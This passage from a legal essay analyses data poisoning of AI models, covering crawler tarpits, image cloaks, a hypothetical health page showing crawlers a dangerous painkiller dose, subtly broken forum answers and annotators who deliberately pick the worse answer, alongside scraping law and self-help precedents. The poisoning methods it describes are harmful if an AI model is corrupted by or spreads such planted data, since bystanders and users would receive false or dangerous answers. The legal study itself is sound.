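The developer still has a decent argument. It asked for the site's ordinary pages and would certainly have refused nonsense designed to spoil its model. The court in *Lennon* gave great weight to purpose, and a tarpit's babble isn't meant to communicate with anybody. The operator also couldn't defend the pages one at a time, since they all come from a single decision to switch the software on.

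But asking what the developer would have said is a strange test when the developer didn't ask the operator for permission either, and the operator had already refused it in robots.txt. The developer also largely controls how many pages it receives, because its crawler can give up after ten, whereas Domestic & General's staff came in on a Monday morning and had to deal with the emails. Nepenthes even sends its pages slowly. Lord Justice Keene's reasoning is therefore not much use against a tarpit.

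*Lennon* probably applies better to poisoned data than to pages that only waste a crawler's time. A developer that sends a crawler onto the open web has to expect slow, useless and endless pages, and can program the crawler to leave them. It is much harder to argue that the developer consented to a false figure that its engineers can't see. On that view, Gamers Nexus would be more exposed under British law than someone who runs Nepenthes without the babble, even though Nepenthes sounds far more aggressive.

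Prosecutors would also have to prove that the operator knew the act was unauthorised. Someone who listed the maze in robots.txt could honestly believe that a crawler entering it anyway had accepted the risk. Aaron B's warning, in capital letters, that Nepenthes is "deliberately malicious code" makes that defence harder for its users. Cloudflare says AI Labyrinth is meant to slow crawlers down and waste their resources, and under the Act even a temporary impairment counts. The company's best answer is that a crawler downloading irrelevant pages is working as its owner designed it.

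People who write tarpit software face a separate risk. Section 3A makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used to commit one of the Act's main offences. If running a tarpit were illegal, a British programmer who gave one away could be guilty without having trapped a crawler. The crawler could be abroad, because the Act covers people in Britain who act against computers in other countries.

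### EU and German law

EU law treats adding data differently from changing it. Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council (2013) requires member states to criminalize illegal data interference, which means deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data, or making it inaccessible. The list does not include adding data, and a false page leaves the rest of a developer's collection unchanged, so the website's operator would probably not be guilty of this offence. A European Commission report in the Cyber Policy Portal describes the offence more loosely, as unlawful interference that impairs the integrity or availability of data. A developer could cite that description, but a court should be slow to convict someone based on a summary.

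The directive's other relevant offence, illegal system interference, does cover putting data into a system, but only if the data seriously hinders or interrupts the system's functioning. A tarpit that ties up a few of a crawler's many connections would hardly do that, and a model that has learned some nonsense can usually still answer questions. Both offences require the person to act intentionally and "without right", so the argument about consent applies here too. Member states may also exclude minor cases, such as those that cause insignificant damage. That exclusion would probably cover most individual website operators.

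The directive is also more lenient than the British Act toward people who write tools. It requires member states to punish them only for a program designed or adapted primarily to commit one of these offences, and only if they intend someone to use it that way.

German law draws a similar distinction. Section 303a of the Criminal Code, which the criminal-policy journal KriPoZ reproduces in its *Anlage 2 Synopse* (2024), punishes with up to two years in prison anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses or alters data, or makes it unusable. Adding a page to someone's collection does none of these things. A prosecutor could argue that the website's operator altered the model, but the developer's own software made the change.

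It is uncertain whether a court would blame the operator for what that software did. Teichmann (2026), in *Mittelbare Täterschaft durch kompromittierte Systeme*, examines who is responsible when computers carry out a crime automatically, using botnets and ransomware as the main examples. Teichmann distinguishes using a machine as a tool, or setting off an automated chain of events, from controlling or deceiving another person. A trap for crawlers seems to involve a little of each. Unlike the owner of a computer in a botnet, an AI developer chooses to crawl the page, keep it and train on it, and those choices might break the link between the operator and the result.

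The German offence that fits poisoning best is computer sabotage, under section 303b. The section, reproduced in Hochschule Mittweida's handout *§ 303b Computersabotage*, applies to anyone who seriously disrupts data processing that is of substantial importance to someone else, including by entering or transmitting data with the intention of disadvantaging another person. The maximum sentence is three years, or five if the processing matters to a business, and an attempt is also punishable. An operator who announces a wish to hurt AI companies has more or less admitted the intention. The prosecutor would still have to show that the operator caused a serious disruption or tried to cause one.

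There is little German writing on the subject. In a student presentation, *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, Schöttner (2026) lists both sections as possibilities and notes that there is not much information.

### What US courts allow crawlers to do

A website operator could more easily justify serving false pages if the crawling were illegal, but in the United States it often isn't. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had kept copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit thought this probably did not violate the ban on unauthorised access in the US hacking statute, because anyone could see the profiles without a password. LinkedIn later won on breach of contract because hiQ had accepted its user agreement, but a company that crawls a site without opening an account usually hasn't accepted such an agreement.

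Websites have therefore turned to section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to protect measures such as the encryption on DVDs. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. A robots.txt file doesn't seem to qualify. According to Particle News' *SerpApi seeks dismissal of Google’s DMCA scraping lawsuit*, the federal judge Sidney Stein declined to treat ignoring one as circumvention. That makes sense, because the file only contains instructions, which a crawler can ignore.

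Google brought a section 1201 claim based on a real barrier, a system called SearchGuard that is meant to keep bots away from its search results. In December 2025 it sued SerpApi, which copies those results and sells them as structured data. Google's complaint covered both the alleged circumvention and the service SerpApi sold to its customers, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on July 20, 2026. She held that SearchGuard can't be controlling access to a copyrighted work when a results page contains nothing under copyright, and Google may not bring that part of the claim again.

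The judge ruled on only one statute and did not close the case completely, so The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself* goes too far in taking the ruling to mean that Google cannot stop others from scraping it. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed* reports that she gave Google 21 days to amend its claims about copyrighted material in the results, such as licensed images. Google would have to allege that the copyright owners had authorised it to protect their works with SearchGuard.

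Reddit has had more success with claims about the same barrier. It alleges that the AI search company Perplexity uses SerpApi to get past SearchGuard and collect pieces of Reddit posts from Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that a court let Reddit's claims about access controls go ahead but dismissed its state-law claims and a claim about tools for copying protected works. Like the Google ruling, this was an early decision on whether the allegations, if true, would support a lawsuit. Jenner & Block's *Google’s Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201’s Expansive Reach* notes that courts have long disagreed about who can sue under Section 1201, what counts as a protective measure and what counts as circumvention.

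A publisher that uses working technology to block bots from its own articles may have a claim under section 1201 when a crawler breaks through. A publisher that relies only on robots.txt probably doesn't, though it may still have a claim for copyright infringement. Even when a crawler copies a page lawfully, the crawler's operator doesn't automatically gain a right to accurate pages.

### Stripping the cloak from a picture

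Section 1201 could also matter to artists, since software such as LightShed can now remove the cloaks that Glaze and Nightshade add. An artist might argue that the cloak is a protective measure and that a developer who removes it breaks the law. No US court appears to have ruled on this argument.

The argument is hard to sustain because a cloak doesn't control access. Anyone can open a cloaked picture, and a crawler can copy it perfectly. The artist could reply that the cloak keeps machines from using the picture properly while letting people enjoy it, and Reddit's case suggests that a barrier aimed only at bots can qualify as an access control. But SearchGuard is supposed to stop a bot from getting the page, whereas a cloak lets the bot take the whole picture and misleads the model afterwards.

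A cloak looks a little more like copy protection. Section 1201 forbids supplying tools that defeat copy protection, but it doesn't forbid defeating it. A developer that wrote its own software and used it privately to remove cloaks from pictures would therefore probably be safe under this part of the section. A company that sold such software would face more risk. Even then, the artist would have to show that the cloak limits copying, when it only makes the copy less useful.

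Damages could be large if a court accepted the argument about access. A successful claimant can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proving any loss. If each picture counted as a separate act, stripping the cloaks from 200 pictures would cost the developer between $40,000 and $500,000. A developer with a good filter can avoid the question by discarding cloaked pictures.

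### Can a developer sue over pages it had no right to copy?

In a criminal case, the developer's own behaviour would not normally be a defence. A prosecutor can charge someone with damaging a computer regardless of what its owner was using it for. The developer's behaviour might still persuade the prosecutor not to bring charges.

Civil courts have more freedom. American judges can refuse an injunction to a claimant with "unclean hands", meaning one whose misconduct is closely connected to the claim. They can also refuse damages to a claimant who was at least equally to blame for the same wrong. In England, since *Patel v Mirza* (2016), judges have considered the purpose of the law the claimant broke, any other public policies involved, and whether rejecting the claim would be proportionate. No court appears to have applied these rules to a developer complaining about poisoned pages.

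The operator would first have to show that the developer did something unlawful, and ignoring robots.txt probably isn't enough. Copyright infringement would be enough, though a developer will usually argue that copying for AI training is fair use. The appeals court's decision for Thomson Reuters in September 2026 shows that this defence can fail, at least when the developer is building a rival product.

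This creates a problem for people who run tarpits, because US copyright protects only works with a human author. The babble in a maze may belong to nobody, in which case a developer that copied only the babble hasn't infringed any copyright. Gamers Nexus is in a stronger position, because a crawler that picks up its false data will usually copy its real writing too. The developer would then be suing over harm from a page it had no right to copy, so its wrongdoing would be very closely connected to its claim.

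I doubt many judges would reject a developer's claim completely, especially if the operator had set out to wreck a model that many people relied on. But they might well reduce the damages, since the developer could have avoided the loss by obeying the site's robots.txt file. The operator could also counterclaim for the copying and demand records of everything the crawler took from the site, and that prospect may deter most developers from suing.

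## Earlier self-help by copyright owners and software vendors

Self-help means protecting one's rights by one's own action rather than through a court, as when a website operator feeds false pages to a crawler instead of suing its owner. AI poisoning, which the lawyer Jonathan Bick calls a "novel" self-help technique, has precedents. Copyright owners and software vendors were interfering with other people's computers long before anyone trained an image generator, and some were taken to court for it.

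### Decoy songs and the Berman bill

In the early 2000s, record companies and their contractors put fake songs on peer-to-peer networks such as KaZaA, where people copied files directly from one another's computers. Users chose files mostly by name, so a decoy had the name of a hit but contained noise, silence or a few seconds of the chorus over and over. Anyone who downloaded it wasted time and had to look for another copy. The companies hoped that people who kept finding fakes would give up and buy the record.

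Decoys are the closest precedent for cloaked pictures, because in both cases the copier fetches a file that isn't what it seems. No court appears to have held a decoy unlawful. The industry was less sure about stronger measures, such as interdiction, which tied up a user's connection with requests so that nobody else could download the file.

Howard Berman, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed a bill to remove the doubt. In *Introduction of the P2P Piracy Prevention Act*, Berman (2002) told the House that a single network accounted for 1.8 billion downloads a month. He argued that copy protection couldn't recall songs already in circulation, that networks without a central server might be impossible to shut down, and that suing individual users would be expensive and almost never recover enough to cover the harm. That left technical countermeasures such as decoys, but he warned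 that these might break various laws, including the CFAA.

His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5211* (2002), would have protected copyright owners from civil and criminal liability for blocking or otherwise impairing unauthorised file trading in their works. It set several limits:

- The owner could not alter or delete files on a user's computer, or impair the integrity of data there.
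- The owner could not cause financial loss to anyone except file traders, or more than $50 of loss per impairment to a trader's other property.
- The owner had to tell the Justice Department at least seven days in advance which technologies it would use.

A user whom the owner had wrongly targeted could sue under the bill only for losses above $250, and only if the owner had no reasonable basis for suspecting infringement. The user also had to complain first to the Attorney General, who had up to 120 days to decide whether the complaint had merit.

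Some press reports described the bill as a licence to hack into people's computers. Tweney's *Spoofing P2P* (2002) disagreed, based on a reading of the text, and Berman's *Frequently Asked Questions about the P2P Piracy Prevention Act (H.R. 5211)* explained that copyright owners could see no more of a person's computer than any other user of the network could. The Heritage Foundation's *Self-Defense* defended the bill by comparing it to car repossession. It noted that lenders may go onto a debtor's land to take back a car, although homeowners may not simply shoot burglars on sight.

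EFF's *The Berman P2P Bill* (2002) objected that the bill gave immunity from almost any law and would harm innocent bystanders. The bill's definitions support the second objection. They defined a "file trader" as anyone who used a peer-to-peer network, so a musician who shared only her own recordings counted as a trader and lost the protection the bill gave to non-users. The bill also counted only monetary costs as losses, so a slow or blocked connection might not count.

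The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and never became law. Its failure left copyright owners without a special exception to the CFAA, but it didn't make decoys illegal, since they may never have needed the bill's protection. The bill would probably not have protected a Nightshade user anyway. It covered only file-sharing networks, and it excluded owners who impaired the integrity of data on the target's computer. A developer would say that a successful Nightshade picture does this to a model.

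### Sony BMG's hidden software

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG tried to prevent copying by putting software on its CDs. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006), it made more than 12.6 million discs that year with one of two copy-protection programs. TV Technology's *Sony BMG compensates consumers for introducing security risks* put the number sold at about 7 million, across 52 titles. When a buyer played a disc on a Windows computer, the program installed itself in a hidden file without the buyer's knowledge. It limited copying but also left the computer open to hackers, and trying to remove one version sometimes crashed the CD drive. Sony BMG at first denied that there was a problem, according to EFF's *FAQ on the Sony BMG settlement*.

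California's lawsuit accused the company of false advertising, unfair business practices and unauthorised access to computers. In December 2006 Sony BMG agreed to pay the state's prosecutors $622,000 in penalties and $128,000 in costs, and to refund Californians up to $175 each for repairs. Texas also received $750,000, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles Suit over CD Rootkit Software* (2006). The Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces Settlement Over Hidden Software CDs* (2006) reported a further $4.25 million settlement with 40 states. The states received $5.75 million in total, less than a dollar for each disc sold, but Sony BMG also had to pay for repairs and exchange discs. A separate settlement with the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, barred the company from installing software without consent.

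Because Sony BMG settled, these cases produced no ruling on whether it had broken the hacking laws. The terms do show that the authorities objected to the concealment, since California required the company to tell buyers about the software before they paid but did not forbid it to restrict copying. The hidden program had also hurt the wrong people, because it affected buyers who had paid for their music and not those who downloaded the same songs from KaZaA.

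### Software that stops working when the customer doesn't pay

As Berman told Congress, software companies already disabled their products when customers broke the licence terms, but this was legally risky unless the customer had agreed to it. *The Danger With Time Bombs* (Grosdidier, 2011) describes the leading American case, *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996). A medical imaging business had bought software and later received an update disk containing a time bomb, code that stops a program on a set date. The vendor wanted to force the business into a new licence agreement.

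The business sued under the CFAA, and the court refused to dismiss the claim. It held that sending disabling code on a floppy disk counted as a transmission, and it ordered the defendants not to withhold the disks that would reset the clock. In a later case, a law firm's customer-management software shut down, forcing the firm to buy an upgrade, and a court also let its claim proceed. Neither ruling outlawed time bombs in general. Grosdidier explains that a vendor and its customer can lawfully agree that the vendor may disable its software, provided the licence sets out the conditions.

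British magistrates dealt with a similar dispute as a criminal case in *R v Whitaker* (1993). A software developer had put a time lock in a program he supplied, and he activated it in a dispute over an unpaid bill. The customer went to the police. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Malware as Job Security* (2011), the case was heard at Scunthorpe Magistrates' Court and the charge was under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, the offence that Lennon later faced. The magistrates convicted the developer but gave him a conditional discharge, so he faced no punishment unless he offended again. The light sentence suggests they had some sympathy for an unpaid supplier. A magistrates' decision doesn't bind other courts.

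Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a vendor can commit a crime by disabling a program he wrote and hasn't been paid for, because it runs on the customer's computer and he may not have the authority to disable it there. MacEwan (2008), in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, calls authority the "keystone" of the Act and borrows an analogy from the legal scholar J.C. Smith, who said that letting a guest into his study to read his books didn't authorise the guest to drink his sherry. Similarly, a customer who lets a vendor install software hasn't necessarily agreed to let the vendor disable it.

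US courts have since had to decide what customers agree to when they accept a vendor's standard terms. One customer sued Sony over an update that made a Sony Dash, a small internet-connected screen, useless. Sony pointed to a licence that allowed automatic updates for purposes such as fixing errors and improving features. The court still let claims under the CFAA and for trespass to chattels go ahead, according to Internet Cases' *Case shows the surprising narrowness of a key hacking statute definition*. But LexBlog reports that a California judge dismissed all the claims in a lawsuit against HP over an update that stopped printers from accepting some rival ink cartridges but let them keep working with HP's own ink.

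The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* sets unusually detailed rules for vendors that disable a customer's software. A business customer must agree separately to any clause that allows this, and accepting the whole licence isn't enough. Before disabling the software, the vendor must give 45 days' notice and explain what the customer did wrong, which leaves time to pay, argue or ask a judge for an injunction. The statute bans the practice in mass-market deals. Even a vendor that follows every step may not disable the software if it has reason to know that doing so will cause substantial harm to public health or safety.

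### The spring gun in *Katko v. Briney*

Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had troubled for ten years. They had boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs, and in June 1967 they fixed a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Mr Briney first aimed it at stomach height, but lowered it to leg height at his wife's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who had broken in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door. The shot blew away much of his leg above the ankle.

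Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and was fined $50. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), but didn't decide whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys' lawyers hadn't raised the point at trial. The court held that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure, even against a thief. It quoted the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which explains that owners can't do with a device what they couldn't lawfully do in person, even if they post a warning.

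Mr Briney had testified that he didn't mean to injure anyone. Justice Larson, who dissented, thought the jury should have considered whether the couple intended to shoot an intruder or only to frighten one away. Iowa's legislature has since gone further than the majority. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or trap that can cause serious injury, whether or not anyone sets it off.

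### A cloaked picture and a false medical page

No court has combined these cases into a single test for lawful self-help. But the outcomes suggest that it matters whether the harm stayed within the defender's own material, whether the defender gave a warning, whether bystanders were hurt, and whether the response was proportionate. Two examples illustrate how these factors might apply to data poisoning. The first is an artist's cloaked picture. The second is a health website whose owner, tired of crawlers, shows only them a page that gives ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller.

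A decoy song spoiled only the download of a song that the record company owned, while Sony BMG's software affected the buyer's whole computer. Glaze is similar to the decoy because it affects only the imitator. Nightshade reaches further because it can spoil a model's pictures of dogs for every user, even if the developer paid for most of the dog pictures it trained on. The false dose doesn't involve the publisher's own material, since nobody owns the facts about a painkiller. Even limiting the harm to one's own work isn't a complete defence, because the customer in *Eisenberg* could sue over a time bomb that disabled the vendor's own software.

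Warnings are harder to compare. The Brineys' keep-out signs didn't mention a gun, just as robots.txt instructions to stay away don't mention poison. Decoys carried no warning, but nobody seems to have treated that as a serious wrong, perhaps because the downloader lost so little. An artist can post a notice beside a cloaked picture, but a crawler may save the picture without the notice, and it may never be read by anyone at the developer. Virginia's 45-day notice, by contrast, must go to a person the customer has named. A warning on the medical page would do even less good, because although it might alert the developer, it wouldn't reach someone who asks a chatbot about painkillers a year later.

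The painkiller user is a bystander who has copied nothing. So are people who ask an image generator for a dog and get a cat, but they have lost a minute and perhaps part of a subscription fee. The severity of the harm to bystanders is the clearest difference between the two examples. Virginia's rule on public health would bar a vendor from risking the painkiller user's life even if the vendor's customer had agreed to the shutdown. The rule applies only to software licences, but it is hard to imagine a court giving more freedom to a publisher with no agreement at all.

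Berman's bill gives a rough measure of proportionality. If a court treated each of 200 cloaked pictures as a separate impairment, his $50 limit would allow $10,000 of damage, a quarter of the $40,000 that the developer in the earlier example spent on repairs. The artist could reply that the developer saved money by not paying for the pictures. But Mr Briney knew the power of his shotgun, whereas the artist can't control how much damage the pictures do, because one cloaked picture may do nothing alone and a good deal alongside thousands of others. The false dose needs no such calculation, because *Katko* rules out serious bodily harm as a way of protecting property. The publisher might say that it wanted to hurt the model and not the patient, but a similar argument failed for the Brineys.

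*Katko* is much less useful to a developer whose only injury is a worse model. The judges were weighing an injury to a man's leg against the protection of some old bottles, whereas a dispute over a cloaked picture involves only property. Katko had admitted to stealing, though, and an artist who poisons a model may be punishing a developer that did nothing illegal. The disabling-code cases fit poorly because the imaging business had bought software that it expected to work, while an artist has not sold or promised the developer anything.

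A spring gun also injures the intruder immediately, while a false dose reaches the patient only after a developer has collected the page, failed to filter it out and released a model that repeats it. A closer comparison might be an office worker who poisons her own lunch because a colleague keeps stealing it, even though she knows he shares the food. The colleague's theft and his failure to notice the odd smell wouldn't excuse her if someone else ate it.

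## Contributors and paid data workers who spoil what they supply

In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a deal that gave OpenAI access to its data. Some contributors were angry that nobody had asked them. The site lets users edit their answers but not delete them, so some replaced theirs with protest messages. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* quotes one user who did this to their highest-rated answers. The user wrote that within an hour moderators had restored the originals and suspended the account for seven days. According to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024), the moderators regarded posts as part of a collective work that users could delete only in exceptional cases.

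Stack Overflow users who replaced their answers with protest messages had accepted the site's terms, whereas an artist who cloaks a picture has usually made no promise to anyone. A claimant suing for breach of contract doesn't have to prove that anyone damaged a computer or intended harm. The protest messages were too obvious to affect a model much, and mostly just withheld good answers. Someone trying to poison a model would change one line of a popular answer so that the code looked right but failed. The site's terms would apply to both kinds of edit.

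### What a user promises a website

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and something of value from each side. A website offers users a place to post in exchange for their posts, and a user accepts its terms by ticking a box or pressing a button next to a notice. Lawyers call this clickwrap, and US courts usually enforce it even if the user didn't read the terms. Courts are more sceptical of browsewrap, where the site only links to its terms and treats anyone who keeps browsing as having agreed. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to terms he hadn't known about, although the bookseller linked to them on every page.

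Under Stack Overflow's terms, users keep the copyright in their posts but allow anyone to copy and adapt them, even commercially, under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit to the author and the same licence for adaptations. Stack Overflow's *What is the license for the content I post?* explains that the licence version depends on the date of the post, with version 4.0 covering everything since May 2018. Users also give the company separate permission to use their posts commercially, and they "cannot revoke permission" later. A protester who edits an answer therefore doesn't cancel anyone's right to use the original, and older copies of the site are easy to find.

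Whether an edit breaks the contract depends on the site's conduct rules. Stack Exchange's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers Stack Overflow and its sister sites, forbids irrelevant or "non-meaningful" content and any attempt to disrupt the network. A protest message that replaces an answer about sorting a list is fairly clearly irrelevant. A subtly broken answer is relevant and looks meaningful, and the policy doesn't require answers to be correct, so the company would have to argue that deliberate sabotage disrupts the network. Under American law, it could also rely on the duty of good faith implied in every contract, which bars each side from destroying the benefit the other bargained for, but English law has no such general duty.

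The company could recover only what the breach had cost it. If an employee on $60 an hour spent ten hours restoring answers, that would be $600. But volunteers do much of the moderating on Stack Overflow, at no cost to the company. When a breach causes no loss, some American courts award a token dollar. In California the claim may fail altogether, as a federal judge held in a 2024 ruling covered by MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. Courts rarely add punitive damages for breach of contract. They can order a user to stop, but the site had already stopped its protesters by suspending them, which its policy allows without notice.

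### Why the developer usually can't sue

A developer that scraped Stack Overflow has no agreement with the site's users about the quality of their answers. It can rely on the Creative Commons licence as permission to copy, but that licence includes a disclaimer. Gentoo Wiki, which also uses version 4.0, reproduces the wording in its *General disclaimer*, which says that contributors offer their material "as-is and as-available" and make no promises about its accuracy or hidden defects. According to Creative Commons' *4.0/Disclaimer of warranties and related issues*, contributors can't change the disclaimer within the licence, but they may separately promise more. Few people who answer programming questions for free will make such a promise.

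OpenAI has a contract with Stack Overflow, so it can complain to Stack Overflow about bad data. It can't sue the user who wrote the data unless it can show that it was an intended beneficiary of the user's promise. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court set three conditions for an outsider to sue on a contract. The outsider must stand to benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the contracting parties, and letting the outsider sue must fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. The claimant couldn't sue the payroll company her employer had hired, even though she would have benefited if it had calculated her wages correctly.

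OpenAI would probably fail for the same reason. Someone who joined Stack Overflow in 2012 and promised not to post nonsense made that promise for the benefit of the site and its readers, and any benefit to an AI company twelve years later was incidental. A website could improve the chances of companies that license its data by stating in its terms that they may enforce its content rules. In England, a 1999 statute would generally let them do so if the terms identified them by name or description.

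The best American test of this idea may come from open-source software. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, sued the television maker Vizio under a licence that requires companies distributing certain software to release its source code. The Conservancy hadn't written the software, but it asked the court to order Vizio to hand over the code. The case was awaiting trial in a California state court when *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) discussed it. A win for the Conservancy would help outsiders enforce public licences, but an AI developer would still have to find a promise of accuracy to enforce.

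A developer that scraped the site against its operator's wishes has a further difficulty in invoking the policy against the user, because the policy also bans automated data-gathering that breaches the site's terms.

### When copyright law overrides a website's terms

Websites have had trouble enforcing their terms against scrapers because contract law is state law, copyright law is federal, and federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called pre-emption. In July 2023 X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells website data. X argued that Bright Data had accepted terms forbidding scraping, partly by opening an X account.

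Judge William Alsup dismissed X's case against Bright Data in May 2024. He held that X hadn't shown any harm from Bright Data's access to its site, and that copyright law overrode the claims about copying and selling posts. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* explains that X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence. The Copyright Act doesn't let the holder of such a licence stop others from copying, so X was trying to use its terms to gain a power that Congress had withheld. Stack Overflow's licence from its users is also non-exclusive, so it would be open to the same argument.

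Rub (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, thought platforms would find the X Corp. ruling much harder to get around than their earlier defeats. Meta had lost to Bright Data a few months before, but only because Bright Data wasn't logged in when it collected the data. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) called the X Corp. ruling arguably a significant departure from older cases, in which courts had asked whether a contract claim contained an "extra element" beyond copying. The firm also thought the result might have been different if X had owned the posts.

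In November 2024 Judge Alsup let X revive its claims about access, because it now alleged that scrapers had caused server failures and forced it to buy millions of dollars of extra capacity. He still rejected the claims about copying and selling, according to MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*. Bright Data had countersued under competition law, and most of its counterclaims survived in April 2025. Two months later the companies reached a settlement in principle and the judge paused the case, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. An appeals court is therefore unlikely to review his reasoning in this case.

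Another judge in the same district has since been more sympathetic to a platform. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that it had scraped Reddit's forums to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copyright, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, she applied a two-part test under which copyright law displaces a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one that copyright grants. Reddit's posts met the first condition, but its claims did not meet the second because they concerned how and why Anthropic had entered the site, the strain on Reddit's servers and Reddit's promises to users about privacy.

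The judge wrote in the order that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was deciding only which court should hear the case and relied on Reddit's allegations. Anthropic's lawyer described the contract as "an allegation of a bargain". The order also doesn't directly contradict Judge Alsup, who had found a conflict with the purposes of copyright law rather than a right equivalent to copyright. Anthropic raised pre-emption again in San Francisco in August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

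None of this is much help to a user who poisons answers. A promise not to fill someone else's website with rubbish has little to do with copying, so the site should be able to enforce it even if Judge Alsup was right. If he was right, though, a site that wants to stop developers from taking its users' posts may have to prove harm to its servers, and a crawler that requests one page at a time might cause none.

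### What paid workers and data sellers promise

Annotators label data or judge a model's answers for money, and the developer often hires them through an intermediary. Tech Policy Press' *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Some intermediaries employ their workers, while others, such as Outlier, treat them as independent contractors and pay them by the task. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes one worker for the intermediary Mercor who had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Her managers never told her whose AI she was training and spoke only of "the client".

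An AI developer is a more plausible beneficiary of a paid annotator's promises than OpenAI was of a Stack Overflow user's, since the annotator's whole job is to produce data for the developer. But when an intermediary hires the annotator, American law still tends to let only the intermediary sue over a broken promise. The *Restatement of Contracts* gives the example of a builder who buys lumber for a customer's building. The customer benefits if the lumber is good but can't enforce the lumber seller's promise. A developer that wants to sue annotators directly should require the intermediary to put that right in the annotators' contracts.

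Annotators' contracts mainly require them to do the work as instructed, and the instructions can be very detailed. One reporter who signed up with Scale AI received 43 pages of instructions, including one to label leggings but not tights, according to Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023). Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts "strictly prohibit" workers from using language models to complete projects. Even if a contract has no clause on sabotage, a worker paid to choose the better of two answers breaches it by deliberately choosing the worse one.

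Companies that sell or license whole datasets usually deal directly with the developer, and both sides have lawyers. Penningtons advises buyers of AI systems to demand rights to audit the supplier, deadlines for reporting incidents, performance standards and data-integrity warranties. A warranty is a promise that something is true, and the seller is liable if it isn't, even if the seller took reasonable care. A buyer with a warranty that nobody has tampered with the data could therefore hold the seller liable without finding out who poisoned it.

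The buyer may also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover specified losses, such as the cost of lawsuits by people the model harms. Sellers respond by capping the total they can owe, often at an amount tied to the price, and by excluding indirect losses such as lost profits. A seller whose data comes from the public web or forum users has good reason to refuse a warranty of accuracy, because its contributors gave it no such warranty.

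### A rater who chose the worst answers on purpose

The clearest public account of sabotage by a paid annotator comes from one anonymous contractor, quoted in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, described sometimes choosing the worst response to sabotage the training, but doubted that this achieved much, "since there are hundreds of other people also rating". Nobody has publicly linked these ratings to a fault in any model, and there is no known lawsuit.

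The same contractor admitted to sometimes choosing at random without paying attention. That also breaches the contract, but it isn't sabotage. Random choices favour neither answer and tend to cancel out over many ratings, whereas consistently reversed ones push the model in the wrong direction. Experiments on poisoned human ratings, discussed later, examine how many reversed ratings it takes to change a model.

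Most of Cox's article concerns a different kind of misconduct, using AI to do the rating, for which several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs. One of them described needing "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Fortune reported that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were already doing this in 2023. These workers may have committed fraud by charging for human judgement they didn't supply, but they wanted to save effort, not harm the model.

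An employer may find it hard to tell deliberate sabotage from a mistake, because a reversed rating looks the same whether the worker was hostile, tired or confused by the instructions. The distinction hardly matters in an ordinary contract claim, since the employer can recover for careless work as well. It becomes important if the employer alleges fraud, which could make the worker liable for far more money.

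### A $5,000 job and a $2 million retraining

Suppose an annotator earns $5,000 for comparing pairs of answers and always marks the worse one as better. The developer discovers this only after training and spends $2 million retraining the model. The annotator's contract lets the developer sue directly.

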